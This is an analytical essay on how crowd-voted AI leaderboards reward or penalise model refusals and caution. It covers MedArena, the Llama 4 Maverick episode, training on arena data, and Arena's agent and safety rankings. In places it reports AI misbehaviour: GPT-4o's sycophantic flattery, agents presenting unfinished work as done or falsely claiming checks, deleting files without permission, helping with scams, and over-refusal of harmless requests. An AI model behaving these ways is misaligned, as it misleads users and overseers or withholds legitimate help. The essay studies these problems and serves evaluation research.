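Suppose the café owner asks whether a pot of rice that has stood on the counter since lunch is safe to serve at dinner. One model's answer is yes, as long as the owner reheats it until it steams. The other's is to throw it away, because bacteria in cooked rice can produce a toxin that reheating doesn't destroy. The first answer is wrong, but the owner votes before anyone has eaten the rice, and that answer is shorter, more reassuring and lets the owner keep the rice.

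A simple formula shows when the careful answer loses. Let d be the probability that the voter notices the error and therefore votes for the careful answer. Let c be the probability that a voter who doesn't notice prefers the confident one. Leaving out ties, the careful answer wins with probability

P(careful answer wins) = 1 − c × (1 − d)

If 20% of voters notice the error and 70% of the rest prefer the confident answer, the careful answer wins 44% of its battles. If 40% notice the error, the careful answer wins 58%. The result for mathematics would fit visitors who spotted the error about 48% of the time and otherwise chose at random. On a medical or legal question, fewer voters may be able to spot the error, and they may have a stronger reason to prefer the reassuring answer.

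Researchers have measured only parts of this process. The mathematics result shows that voters miss some errors, as does Chiang and colleagues' study, in which visitors and fact-checking students sometimes disagreed. Technical disclaimers had a low win rate in Pasch's data, which suggests that caution loses votes, but Pasch did not check which answers were correct.

The claim that a confident unsafe answer beats a careful one on medical questions is therefore an inference from these results. The same claim about computer security is also an inference. A visitor who asks for a login page can see whether it works, but may not notice that it stores passwords without encrypting them. Because programming prompts are so common, missed security flaws could affect far more votes than mistakes about medicine.

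Arena has started to measure some of these errors itself. A ranking it launched in July 2026 combines votes with labels for the factual accuracy of claims in the replies, giving the labels a default weight of 25%. According to Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards*, visitors must switch this adjustment on, and a claim counts as factual if credible internet sources confirm it. The adjustment could penalise the false claim about reheating rice. It would be less likely to catch an answer that contains only true statements but omits a necessary warning.

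### An arena for clinicians

One remedy is to let only people with the relevant training vote. *MedArena* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a medical arena open only to clinicians. Users in the United States prove they hold a licence, while those elsewhere give credentials the site can't verify. Battles work much as they do in Arena, but users can also explain their choice. By November 2025, 357 users had cast 1,571 votes on 12 models.

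Most of the questions differed from medical exam questions. Only about a third asked for medical facts or evidence. Another third concerned treatments and guidelines, such as which antibiotic tablets to give a pneumonia patient leaving hospital, and about a fifth described a case to diagnose. A general arena may receive such questions too, but its voters would be less likely to know whether the recommended drug was right.

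Clinicians gave a reason for 153 of their votes. About a third of these reasons concerned depth and detail, about a fifth accuracy, and about a tenth references and current guidelines. Clinicians may still care a lot about accuracy, because when both answers are correct, as in most of the mathematics battles, voters have to decide on something else.

Some of the reasons involve errors that a layperson would probably miss. One clinician noticed that a model had cited a nonexistent reference. Another rejected both descriptions of a microscope image, either of which could have won in an ordinary arena, because one model had named the wrong disease and the other had mistaken brain tissue for liver.

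Presentation influenced clinicians as well. Bold text was associated with more wins and lists with fewer, while length had no clear effect once the analysis included the other features. Wu and colleagues emphasise that adjusting for style hardly changed the ranking, with a correlation of 0.96 between the two sets of ratings. But some gaps between models changed considerably. Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking's lead over Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 257 points to 161. Formatting may account for over a third of that lead, although the margins of error are wide, at about 50 points or more in most cases.

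MedArena also can't measure how often clinicians choose a wrong answer, because it records their preferences but not whether the answers were correct. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that "incorrect but persuasive answers could be over-preferred". Clinicians took a median of 55 seconds to judge a pair of answers, which is enough time to spot a familiar mistake but not to look up every dose.

Restricting who can vote also makes votes scarce. MedArena has about 260 votes per model on average, far below Arena's minimum of 1,000. In neurology, the top model's win rate came from only 13 comparisons. Rare but dangerous errors, such as a missed drug interaction, would be hard to detect with so few votes.

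### Arena's expert prompts

Arena selects prompts instead of voters, which is cheaper. LMArena's *Arena Expert and Occupational Categories* explains that a language model estimates whether someone with expertise wrote each prompt. About 5.5% of prompts are tagged "expert". Another model assigns prompts to 23 occupational fields. The eight largest fields, which include "medicine and healthcare" and "law and government", have their own rankings.

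An Arena help page describes the expert prompts as the work of "expert contributors", but the expert tag depends only on the prompt's text. A student who pastes in an exam question could receive it, while a surgeon who asks a short, plain question might not. The rankings for medicine and law don't require expertise and cover questions about these subjects from anyone.

Expert prompts separate the models more clearly than prompts in general. The scores of the top 30 models covered a range of 84 points on expert prompts, compared with an average of 56 in random samples of the same number of votes from all prompts. Because the number of votes was the same, having fewer votes cannot alone explain the wider range.

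Some models also rank in a different order on expert prompts. In data from December 2025, LMArena's *Studying the Frontier* gives Grok 4.1 a general score of 1,465, 5 points ahead of Claude Opus 4.5 at 1,460. On expert prompts, Claude scored 1,545, 105 points ahead of Grok at 1,440.

LMArena attributes the larger differences to experts' higher standards. That is plausible, but harder prompts could have the same effect even if the voters were no more demanding. A wider spread shows that voters distinguish the models more consistently, but they could do so without choosing the correct answer, for example if they all fell for the same persuasive mistake.

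LMArena checked the ranking against GDPval, an OpenAI test of professional tasks judged by experts. Among the models in both, Claude Opus 4.1 came first and GPT-4o last, while GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro swapped places. This is encouraging, but the comparison covers only five models and concerns general work quality, not unsafe advice.

The expert slice also leaves out prompts from many of the people most likely to miss an error. LMArena's examples of hard but non-expert prompts include a question about enforcing an adjudication order in India. Someone who has to ask this may be unable to tell a correct procedure from an invented one. A slice without such prompts may better measure a model's ability, but it is a weaker measure of how safely the model advises people who depend on it.

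Voters in a profession may also have different preferences from other people who ask about the same topic. *How Profession Shapes LLM Usage* (Gu, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 100,000 battles from Showdown, a comparison platform run by the data company Scale AI, and found that a user's profession, not just the topic, strongly influences which models the user prefers. Legal professionals, for instance, use the models heavily for drafting. A ranking based on all visitors' votes on legal prompts may therefore differ from one based on lawyers' votes. Neither ranking would measure whether the law cited in an answer exists.

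### Preferences and mistakes

Developers can reasonably reply that votes on contested questions record real preferences that they need to know about. If users dislike a model that avoids every political question, that is useful information even when the model is following its developer's policy. With the flyers in the Oversight Board's test, for example, a visitor who votes against a refusal to satirise a government may have a better case than the developer whose model refused. Replacing visitors with a panel of experts would not remove the problem of values, because the experts would bring their own.

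This reply is convincing for questions of taste and for many political ones, but not for the pot of rice. The café owner wants to serve safe food and would vote differently after learning about the toxin, so the vote for reheating is a mistake by the owner's own standards. Two voters who disagree about whether a model should take sides over Taiwan might remain just as far apart after learning more, and neither has made a mistake.

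A single ranking shows overall preferences but not who prefers which model. In PRISM's representative sample from the United States, participants chose the most popular model in only 45% of the conversations in which it appeared, usually alongside three others. Kirk and colleagues also simulated letting different groups choose one model for everyone. The choices of a panel of 100 white participants seemed to work well for the population as a whole, but were worse for non-white participants than those of a representative panel.

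Differences between individual ratings call for some caution, because people use rating scales differently and some variation is noise. Eight participants who received the same polite reply to "hello" rated it anywhere from 21 to 100. Three participants asked whether God exists and received the one-word answer "yes" from the same model. One rated it 71 and the other two rated it 17, but that gap may not reflect a disagreement about religion.

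People's choices can also differ from what they say they want. Before their conversations, PRISM participants rated the importance of various qualities in a reply from 0 to 100. Being safe and not risking harm to anyone averaged 80, while reflecting the participant's own values averaged 54. Across the qualities surveyed, these ratings were only weakly related to the reasons participants later gave for choosing a reply. A developer who looked only at the choices could miss a concern for safety that most users share but that seldom decides an individual comparison.

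Developers can also use these disagreements without averaging them away. *PRISM-X* (2026) uses the PRISM data to study models fine-tuned to individual users. Such a model could give one person a direct opinion and another a survey of the arguments. But personalisation would not help the café owner, who would still prefer to hear that the rice is safe.

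## How rankings reach model training and release decisions

A ranking affects how models behave only if developers act on it. They can use arena scores to choose which version of a model to release, train on arena prompts and votes, or adjust their models to win users who consult the ranking. There is good evidence that arenas influence developers, but much less evidence that this influence makes models less cautious.

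### Choosing a version to release

Developers often end up with several versions of a model that are similar in quality but better at different tasks, and a clear lead in an arena can settle which one they release. A developer could test many versions there and publish only the best one's score. In a sample of arena battles from January to March 2025, Singh and colleagues found 27 unreleased versions from Meta and 10 from Google. Meta had another 16 in the image arena.

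Picking the highest of many scores biases the result upward, because every score is partly luck. Singh and colleagues simulated this but report the gain inconsistently, as about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. Arena objected that the simulation arbitrarily assumes how much versions vary. It estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which shrinks to zero as new visitors vote.

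Singh and colleagues, several of whom work at the model developer Cohere, also entered two identical copies of one of its models in the ranking. One scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four other models in between. Arena correctly replied that the margins of error overlap, so the scores don't differ reliably. But a developer who publishes only the higher score still benefits from luck until enough new votes come in. Two different versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models in between.

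The two sides also disagree about fairness. Singh and colleagues describe private testing as an unstated policy that favoured a few companies, and found no unreleased models from academic labs. Arena answered that it had published its policy in March 2024, that any developer could enter as many versions as capacity allowed, and that Cohere itself had tested nine unreleased models since January 2025. It promised that if a developer had tested more than ten versions at once, it would label the score "provisional" until 2,000 new votes had come in.

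For safety, real differences between versions matter more than luck. New votes correct scores inflated by luck, which favours no particular behaviour, but they don't remove an advantage that comes from behaviour visitors like. Arena argues that a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. If visitors dislike refusals, though, the highest-scoring version will tend to be one that refuses less.

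A rough calculation suggests that this effect is small unless the versions differ a lot in caution. Suppose a developer tests ten versions whose refusal rates have a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. Each point costs about 1.5 rating points, as calculated earlier. Suppose also that all other differences, including luck, have a standard deviation of 15 rating points. The highest of ten scores is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner's expected refusal rate is below average by

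1.54 × 1.5 / √(1.5² + 15²) ≈ 0.15 percentage points

If the refusal rates varied three times as much, the drop would be about 1.3 percentage points. Choosing by arena score could therefore make a noticeable difference if a developer deliberately tested strict and permissive versions side by side, but not if the versions differed mainly in style or ability.

### Llama 4 Maverick

The best-known case of a model made for an arena is Llama 4 Maverick, which Meta released in April 2025. Meta's launch text advertised an LMArena score of 1,417 for an "experimental chat version". On 8 April, LMArena stated that the version Meta had entered was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and that Meta should have made this clearer. The software developer Willison (2025) quotes both statements.

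The publicly downloadable version did much worse. It ranked 32nd on 11 April, according to a post quoted in Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*. By November 2026 it was 260th in Arena's text ranking, though most of that further drop probably reflects newer models. Meta replied that it experiments with many versions and that the customised version it had submitted was optimised for chat. According to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*, LMArena's rules did not specifically forbid customised versions. LMArena then said it was updating its policies.

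LMArena also published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's battles, in which the model wrote longer answers with more formatting and frequent emoticons (The Decoder, *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests*, 2025). The episode is therefore evidence that a developer adapted a model's style to arena voters, but it doesn't establish that Meta also made the model less cautious. Since the published battles include the prompts and answers, a researcher could check this by counting the refusals and comparing them with the downloadable model's replies to the same prompts.

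### Training on arena prompts and votes

Developers can also learn from the prompts and votes themselves. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google's models received 19.2% of all arena data up to April 2025, and OpenAI's received 20.4%. The 83 open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, together received 29.7%. Another 41 models, whose makers publish more than the weights, received 8.9%.

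Arena objected to an estimate of 8.8% for open models, because by its own count their share was 40.9%. The disagreement is mostly about definitions, since Singh and colleagues' estimate rises to 38.6% when open-weight models are counted along with the more fully open ones. But how often models appear still differs widely between companies. On their busiest days, single models from Google and OpenAI appeared in up to 34% of battles, compared with 3.3% for a model from the start-up Reka. Arena says it shows the best models more often to give visitors a better experience, and that the largest labs often have several of them.

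How much arena data a developer gets also depends on where its model runs. A developer that runs the model on its own servers sees every prompt the arena sends to it. Developers whose models run elsewhere could request only 20% of the data involving their models. Old prompts help developers prepare for future battles because visitors submit some of them again. Singh and colleagues found that 7.3% of the prompts they received in December 2024 reappeared word for word in January.

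To measure the effect of training on arena data, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a 7-billion-parameter model, varying only the share of training examples that came from arena battles. They then tested the copies on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the arena. For each prompt, GPT-4o compared the copy's answer with one from Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and picked the winner.

| Share of arena data in training | Win rate on Arena-Hard | Score on MMLU |
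|---|---|---|
| None | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The often-quoted gain of 112% is the relative increase from 23.5% to 49.9%, a rise of 26.4 percentage points. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell slightly, so the arena data improved performance on arena-like prompts but not on every kind of task.

Arena replied that Arena-Hard is a fixed test with an LLM judge and no human votes, so the result does not show a 112% gain in the arena itself. Singh and colleagues point out that Arena-Hard's ranking has a 98.6% correlation with the arena's. However, a close match between rankings of existing models doesn't guarantee that a model trained on arena data would improve equally on both. Arena is right about the number, but training on arena prompts probably still helps in the arena, by an amount the experiment can't establish.

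The experiment also doesn't show how arena data affects safety, because neither Arena-Hard nor MMLU measures how a model handles dangerous requests. The effect could depend on whether developers use the prompts or the votes. Developers who use only the prompts can still write the answers they want, including refusals, but using the votes as a reward also trains the model to avoid the refusals that visitors dislike, unless other data counteracts this. In the votes that Anthropic collected for safety training, by contrast, Movva and colleagues found that voters preferred refusals when requests were violent or illegal.

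Votes could affect training much more than they affect the ranking. In the ranking, a model that refuses the café owner's request for invented reviews can make up for it with good programming answers. In training, the reward compares possible answers to the same prompt. If the reviews score higher than the refusal, the model can learn to write them without giving up anything on programming. Such requests are rare, so refusing them does little harm to a model's rating, but a developer who trains on the votes could still make the model less cautious, although having few examples makes this less reliable.

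Singh and colleagues think developers probably use the arena data they receive, given what is at stake, but they don't show that any company has used arena votes to train a model to refuse less.

### The GPT-4o update

A better-documented example of user feedback changing a model comes from outside arenas. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

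OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how an update made GPT‑4o more sycophantic. The company trains its models with several reward signals, which cover qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

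Automated tests of the update looked good, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI launched the update because of the positive response from users. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users, and the company had no release test for sycophancy. It has since promised to consider blocking launches over problems such as deception and unreliable behaviour.

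The GPT-4o case is documented evidence that user feedback can affect a behaviour that matters for safety, but it is only a parallel to arenas. A thumbs-up rates a single answer, often from a model the user already knows. OpenAI also changed several things at once and can only say that the feedback probably amplified the problem. The behaviour was excessive agreement, not a greater willingness to help with dangerous requests. Arena voters may well reward agreement too, but this case doesn't show how strongly.

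### Competing for users

Arenas could influence developers even if none trained on the data, because customers use rankings to choose models. Companies often rely on rankings to narrow down hundreds of models, according to MIT News. A developer might then worry that refusals will drive customers to a more permissive rival.

*User preferences for large language model refusals* (Kireyev and Vitorino, 2025) studied this kind of competition by fitting a discrete choice model, which infers what people value from the options they pick, to LMArena data. In this model, users decide whether to write a safe or a risky prompt, and which language model gives the best response, taking into account that it might refuse. Proprietary models gave better answers and had larger market shares, but they also refused more often than open-source ones, which allowed weaker open-source models to compete on risky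 prompts.

As a simplified example, suppose a proprietary model's answers are worth 10 to a user and an open model's are worth 7. The proprietary model refuses 40% of risky prompts, and a refusal is worth nothing, so its responses to those prompts are worth 6 on average. People with risky prompts therefore choose the open model, and everyone else chooses the proprietary one. If a tenth of users have risky prompts, the open model has 10% of the market.

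Now suppose a regulator requires both models to refuse at the same rate. If both refuse 40% of risky prompts, the proprietary model is worth 6 on them and the open model 4.2. If neither refuses, the values are 10 and 7. The proprietary model wins every user in both cases. Kireyev and Vitorino conclude that uniform moderation rules could increase market concentration and harm competition. Their framework is meant to find the moderation policies with the best trade-offs between concentration and safety.

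In this study, developers whose models refused risky requests lost some users to permissive rivals, but the strict models kept the larger market shares. The strength of the incentive to be permissive depends on how many users have risky prompts and how much those users are worth to the company, and the study's abstract gives only the direction of the effects, not their size. Market shares estimated from arena votes are also uncertain, because people voting in a battle neither choose the models nor pay for them. Still, the data of Zheng and colleagues fit the idea that people take risky requests to permissive models, since flagged conversations were much more common with Vicuna-33B than with six other models.

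### Training for safety separately

Developers don't have to let user preferences decide how a model treats dangerous requests. Kim and Kumar (2026), in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, describe a training method that uses different rewards for harmful and harmless prompts. On a harmful prompt, the reward for the final answer y is

r(y) = 1 − M(y)

where M(y) is the highest harm score that a moderation classifier gives the answer. On a harmless prompt, the reward is the average of two helpfulness scores, one from a general reward model and one from an LLM judge. (A further reward applies to the model's reasoning before it answers.)

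With rewards like these, users' preference for a harmful answer can't outweigh its harm, because helpfulness doesn't count on harmful prompts. But this depends on the developer sorting prompts correctly. If the developer files the request for invented reviews under harmless prompts, the model earns a reward for writing them. The classifier can also miss the harm in an answer, as it probably would with the reviews.

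Safety training often creates the opposite problem, over-refusal, as Kim and Kumar note. Arena votes could help correct this, especially since most of the ethical refusals in Pasch's data were responses to unflagged prompts. Kim and Kumar trained a small research model, so their work shows how developers can separate the two goals, not how large companies do it.

OpenAI's account suggests that user preferences have the most influence inside a company on behaviour that safety tests don't cover. A model that explained how to build a weapon would probably fail a safety test and not be released, but in April 2025 no such test would have checked whether a model called the café owner's plan to borrow heavily for a second café brilliant. If arenas do make models less safe, the change may be easier to find in flattery and false reassurance than in answers to plainly dangerous requests.

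### Whether cautious models rank high

Neither the Maverick case nor the GPT-4o case shows a developer reducing refusals to climb an arena ranking, so the claim that arenas push developers towards less caution needs an indirect test. If refusing greatly lowered a model's ranking, few models that refuse often should appear near the top. *RefusalBench* (2026) reports refusal rates for prompts about biological research, including a benign tier. Three of the models it tested have known places in Arena's text ranking of 22 November 2026.

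| Model | Refused in *RefusalBench* | Place in the text ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 97.2% | 10th at its high setting, 14th otherwise |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0% | 175th (138th for an updated version) |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 0.6% | 301st |

Claude Opus 4.7 refused almost every prompt in this test, including 91.7% of the benign ones, and ranks far above DeepSeek R1 and Nova Pro, which refused almost nothing. Heavy refusal on one subject clearly doesn't keep a model out of the top ten. The ranking gap doesn't show that refusing helps, because those two models are much older and less capable, and ability affects a rating far more than refusals do.

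The prompt mix explains how both results can be true. Even if one arena prompt in 200 were a biology question of this kind, and Opus 4.7 refused and lost every time, its rating would fall by only about 2 points. Claude models refuse much less on other sensitive subjects, so a model can be extremely cautious about biology and still rarely refuse an ordinary visitor. *Claude Opus 4.5 model card alignment and safety* reports that in Anthropic's own tests of harmless requests on potentially sensitive topics, Opus 4.5 refused 0.23%, Opus 4.1 0.13% and Sonnet 4.5 0.05%.

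Refusal rates also depend on how a tester frames the request. Under a different framing in *RefusalBench*, Nova Pro's rate rose from 0.6% to 86.7% and DeepSeek R1's from 0% to 31.1%. So a benchmark figure can't replace a count of how often a model refuses in the arena.

Part of the caution may come from a classifier in front of the model rather than from the model. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) tested Claude Opus 5 on OR-Bench-Hard, a set of harmless prompts that look dangerous. The classifier blocked 17.4% of them, and the model refused another 6.2%. Anthropic, however, reports that Opus 5 has one of the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model. Both findings can be true if Anthropic's figure leaves out the classifier's blocks or comes from easier prompts.

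Across all 7,664 prompts in the same study, the classifier blocked Opus 5 a total of 794 times, compared with 146 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and 38 and 19 for two Gemini models. Later Anthropic and Google models have since led the text ranking. *Gemini 4 系列包揽 Arena 文本榜前三* (杨, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 took first place on 27 September 2026 and lost it four days later to Gemini 4 Argon. By 22 November, Gemini models held the top three places and Claude models the fifth to tenth. OpenAI had no models in the top 15, despite having far fewer blocks than Anthropic in the classifier study. *Google prend la tête, un seul classement ne suffit plus* (Souissi, 2026) also notes that OpenAI's models do better on standard tests than in human preferences. Companies with few blocks rank both at the top and further down, which again suggests that other qualities influence rank most.

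Claude Fable 5's sixth place is harder to interpret. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the testing company Vals AI found the model refused nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. But Anthropic can pass a blocked request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which answers instead. This happened on about 8% of tasks in a test by another company, Artificial Analysis, while Anthropic's early data, quoted by Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, showed no such fallback in more than 95% of sessions. If Arena uses the fallback, visitors may see a helpful answer where Fable 5 alone would have given none, and its rank would be weak evidence of how voters treat strict models.

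Fable 5 could also allow a better test. Anthropic says that in sessions without a fallback, it performs effectively the same as Claude Mythos 5, which has more restricted access. If Arena entered both models with the fallback switched off and compared the votes they received on the same prompts, most of the difference would come from the safeguards rather than the models' ability.

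## Reweighted rankings and separate safety leaderboards

A model can lose rating points for a justified refusal, and a dangerous answer hardly changes its rank. Proposed fixes change which prompts count, who judges the answers, or both. Changing only which prompts count is easiest, because it can use existing votes.

### Category rankings and Prompt-to-Leaderboard

For a category ranking, Arena fits ratings only to visitors' votes on prompts with a particular label, such as coding. A model's category rank can differ greatly from its overall rank. In the 2025 data that Jung and colleagues analysed, MiniMax-M1 was 19th overall but first in mathematics, with 138 wins and 30 losses.

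Prompt-to-Leaderboard, a method that Jung and colleagues cite, narrows the slice to a single prompt. It uses a language model trained on arena votes, which reads a prompt x and predicts a Bradley–Terry coefficient for every ranked model. The fixed coefficient ξ_m becomes a function of the prompt:

P(m beats n on x) = 1 / (1 + e^(ξ_n(x) − ξ_m(x)))

The method can rank models for a prompt nobody has sent before because it learns from votes on similar prompts. But it still predicts what visitors would prefer. For the café owner's request for ten invented reviews, an accurate prediction would probably rank models that write them above models that decline.

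Routers can also use predictions of this kind to choose which model answers a prompt. In February 2026, Arena released Max, a router that uses more than 5 million votes to send each prompt to the model it rates as most capable of answering it. Arena did not mention a separate rule for dangerous requests in its announcement. Without one, a router trained on votes would tend to send such requests to permissive models, so a model that refuses them could lose those conversations entirely, not just a few points in the overall ranking.

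### Giving sensitive prompts more weight

Giving sensitive prompts more weight to make up for their rarity increases the penalty for refusing if the same visitors judge the answers.

The size of the increase can be calculated from Pasch's figures. Ethical refusals of flagged prompts won about 34% of their battles, counting ties as half a win. Suppose two models are otherwise equal, but one declines every flagged prompt and the other answers them all.

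| Weight of flagged prompts in the ranking | Rating of the model that declines, relative to the other |
|---|---|
| 3% | −3 |
| 10% | −11 |
| 50% | −56 |
| 100% | −115 |

A "safety" category based only on visitors' votes on flagged prompts would therefore put the model that declines 115 points behind. The real gap could be larger, because some opponents in Pasch's battles also declined. Readers would probably take a high rank in this category as a sign of safety, although it would partly reflect willingness to comply.

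Publishing the category would also give developers a new target. Jung and colleagues warn that developers might adapt to voters' preferences by changing how their models refuse, but only on sensitive topics. Doing so would gain a model a point or two in the overall ranking, but it could account for most of the difference between two models in a ranking of sensitive prompts.

Extra weight is more useful for measuring over-refusal. If a category contained only harmless requests that look dangerous, such as the customer's honest complaint about cold soup, visitors' dislike of refusals would penalize models that over-refuse. But somebody would first have to separate these requests from the harmful ones, and the moderation classifier can't do that reliably.

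Reweighting also makes the scores less precise. If flagged prompts supply 3% of the votes but receive half the weight, each of those votes counts about 32 times as much as any other. A standard formula gives the number of equally weighted votes that would be as informative:

effective votes = n / (W² / s + (1 − W)² / (1 − s))

Here n is the number of votes, s is the share of them on flagged prompts, and W is the weight those prompts receive. With s = 0.03 and W = 0.5, the result is 0.116 × n. A score based on 43,000 votes would be about as precise as one based on 5,000 ordinary votes, and a margin of ±4 points would grow to about ±12.

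### Style control

Style control changes neither the prompts nor the judges. It keeps all the votes and tries to remove the part of each result that comes from length and formatting. Arena does this by adding style differences to the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(ξ_A − ξ_B + β × z))

In this formula, z is the difference between the two answers in a feature such as length, and β measures how much voters favour that feature. The formula has one such term for each feature. Fitting it estimates β and the models' coefficients together, so a model gets no credit for extra wins that length alone explains.

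Refusals are usually short and plain, so style control should remove some of the penalty for them. It probably leaves most of the penalty, because the estimates by Pasch and by Movva and colleagues were already adjusted for length. Visitors mainly mind that the model didn't do the task, which isn't a matter of style.

A single β for each feature can also hide preferences that vary from prompt to prompt. Jung and colleagues looked at mathematics battles in which both replies were correct and had GPT-5.2 label each reply's explanation style. Conciseness appeared in 50% of the winning replies and elaboration (added context or explanation) in 48%. If some visitors reward short answers and others reward long ones, the two effects can cancel out, leaving β close to zero even though length decided many of the votes.

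Jung and colleagues found that when visitors chose between two correct replies, the replies also had less in common than replies paired at random. The correct pairs' average Jaccard similarity, the number of characteristics two replies share divided by the number that appear in either, was 0.3, compared with 0.5 for random pairs. That fits the idea that visitors chose between these replies on style, although the same language model supplied all the labels.

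A ranking's designers could go further and add refusal to the formula as another feature. A model would then neither gain nor lose from the average effect of a refusal. This would remove the incentive to comply with dangerous requests, but it would also remove the incentive to stop declining harmless ones. About three-quarters of the penalty for refusing comes from prompts that the classifier did not flag.

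### Choosing the weights yourself

Jung and colleagues let users set their own weights instead of looking for one correct set. Their web interface, built on the 2025 arena data and their topic hierarchy, changes the mix of prompts but keeps the visitors' votes. They say they aim to move control over the mix from the arena's crowd to people who build applications with language models.

On the left of the screen, a user opens a tree of categories, selects some, excludes others and adjusts their weights. A magnifying-glass icon shows example prompts, because a category's name may not describe its contents well. On the right is a ranking of the models, which updates whenever the user changes a weight. A coloured cell shows each model's win rate in each selected category. Users can click on a cell to read the prompts behind it, or point at it to see the margin of error.

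Jung and colleagues illustrate this with an invented user, Priya, whose team is building a tutoring app for teenagers. She drops the programming categories, keeps school subjects, removes overly advanced topics and gives extra weight to explanations suited to the audience. Two models come out ahead, one better at mathematics and physics, the other more consistent and stronger in languages.

In the example, Priya is comparing about ten models her team has tuned. The public arena data contains no votes on such models, so a real team would first have to collect comparisons. A team could more easily use the interface to narrow down the 53 public models in the data, though newer models have since overtaken most of them.

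To see how practitioners would use the tool, Jung and colleagues interviewed ten people who had developed or evaluated AI models. They included engineers, a security consultant, a credit data analyst, a university lecturer and graduate students, with an average of 5.5 years' experience. In a 45-minute Zoom session, each participant inspected different kinds of prompts and watched the rankings change as they emphasised what mattered for their own work.

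Jung and colleagues conclude that the interface makes rankings more transparent and helps people evaluate models for their own situation. Ten interviews can support the narrower claim that practitioners can use such a tool and find reasons to question the overall ranking, but not the claim that people choose better or safer models with it. Testing that would require comparing their choices with those of people who saw only the usual ranking.

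Like any other reweighting, the interface still ranks models by visitors' preferences, which is a weakness when judging safety. Suppose a charity that answers questions about mental health gives most of the weight to the health and wellness category. The resulting ranking will include votes from people who liked a reassuring but wrong answer. The ranking would not reveal this problem, though reading the example prompts and replies might.

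Weighting separate measures instead of kinds of prompt avoids this. Dynaboard, an earlier system that Jung and colleagues cite, lets users weight measures such as accuracy and robustness. Arena's factuality ranking similarly mixes votes with accuracy labels. A safety measure with its own judge could be added to a combined score in the same way, so that visitors' preferences would no longer decide the result on dangerous requests.

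### Signals from agent sessions

Arena also ranks agents, which are models that use tools to carry out multi-step tasks. Its Agent Arena, launched in June 2026, uses different prompts and a different form of judgement. Users ask an agent to write software, research a question or produce a document, and they do not vote between two answers. In one week, Arena counted 160,480 tasks, of which 17.5% were writing code and 10.8% were research and lookup.

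The platform assigns a model to each session at random and compares what happens with different models. For each signal, a model's score is the difference between its expected outcome and the average outcome across the models. Because the assignment is random, a model can't score well merely by attracting easy tasks or generous users. The first version of the ranking averaged five signals:

- whether the user finally approved or disapproved of the work
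- whether praise outnumbered complaints in the user's messages
- whether the user accepted the agent's response to a correction
- how quickly the agent recovered from a failed command
- whether the agent tried to use a tool that doesn't exist

The last two signals come from the software environment, but the first three depend on the person who made the request. Suppose the café owner asks an agent to open accounts on a review site and post the ten invented reviews. If the agent posts them, the owner may well approve and praise it. If it declines, the owner may disapprove, complain and tell it to do the job anyway. If the system treats that last message as a correction, continued refusal would count as a failure to accept it, and one justified refusal could lower three of the five signals.

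Arena also observed that agents in these sessions sometimes push back against users, but usually only sound firm and give way under further pressure. Arena calls this "bluster". Agents occasionally present incomplete work as finished, which Arena calls "bluffing". Users who don't notice the missing part may approve the work, and that approval can reward the agent for misleading them.

Arena revised its methodology on 18 November 2026. Arena's *Coding Index* (2026), dated four days later, draws on 1,064,228 sessions with 69 models and lists four signals: task completion, praise versus complaint, steerability and the reliability of commands. None measures whether an agent declined a request it should have.

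### The Alignment Index

In October 2026, Arena added the Alignment Index to cover behaviour that users may miss. Arena describes it as a measure of how well models act in line with human intent. The index compares 27 models across 90,000 real agent sessions. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 were among the highest-scoring models, and newer generations generally did better than older ones.

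The index keeps ordinary users' tasks but applies a standard other than user satisfaction. The failures Arena reports include deleting files without permission and falsely claiming to have carried out checks. A user might not discover either until much later, if at all.

Both failures harm the person the agent is working for. But when that person wants to deceive others, an agent follows their intent by helping with the deception, as it would if it posted the café owner's reviews as instructed. A high score on the Alignment Index is therefore better evidence that an agent is honest and careful with its user than that it will refuse to help with fraud.

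### Arena's agent safety ranking

On 3 December 2026, Arena published its first ranking of how often agents help with dangerous requests. This ranking changes both the prompts and the judge. According to *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 凤凰网科技, Arena searched 180,000 real conversations and selected 735 requests that a model should refuse, involving cyberattacks, scams and invasions of privacy. It tested each of 15 open-weight models five times on every request. The agents worked in a sandbox with no access to the internet or real accounts, and other models graded whether the agent had actually helped in each run.

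The 735 requests are 0.4% of the conversations, but Arena selected them for a test, not to estimate how common dangerous prompts are. The true share could be higher if Arena left out duplicates, unclear cases or kinds of harm it did not intend to test.

On average, the models complied in about 15% of runs. The rates for individual models differed widely:

| Model | Runs in which it complied |
|---|---|
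| Inkling 2 Small (Thinking Machines) | 3.6% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot) | 8.4% |
| Average of the 15 models | about 15% |
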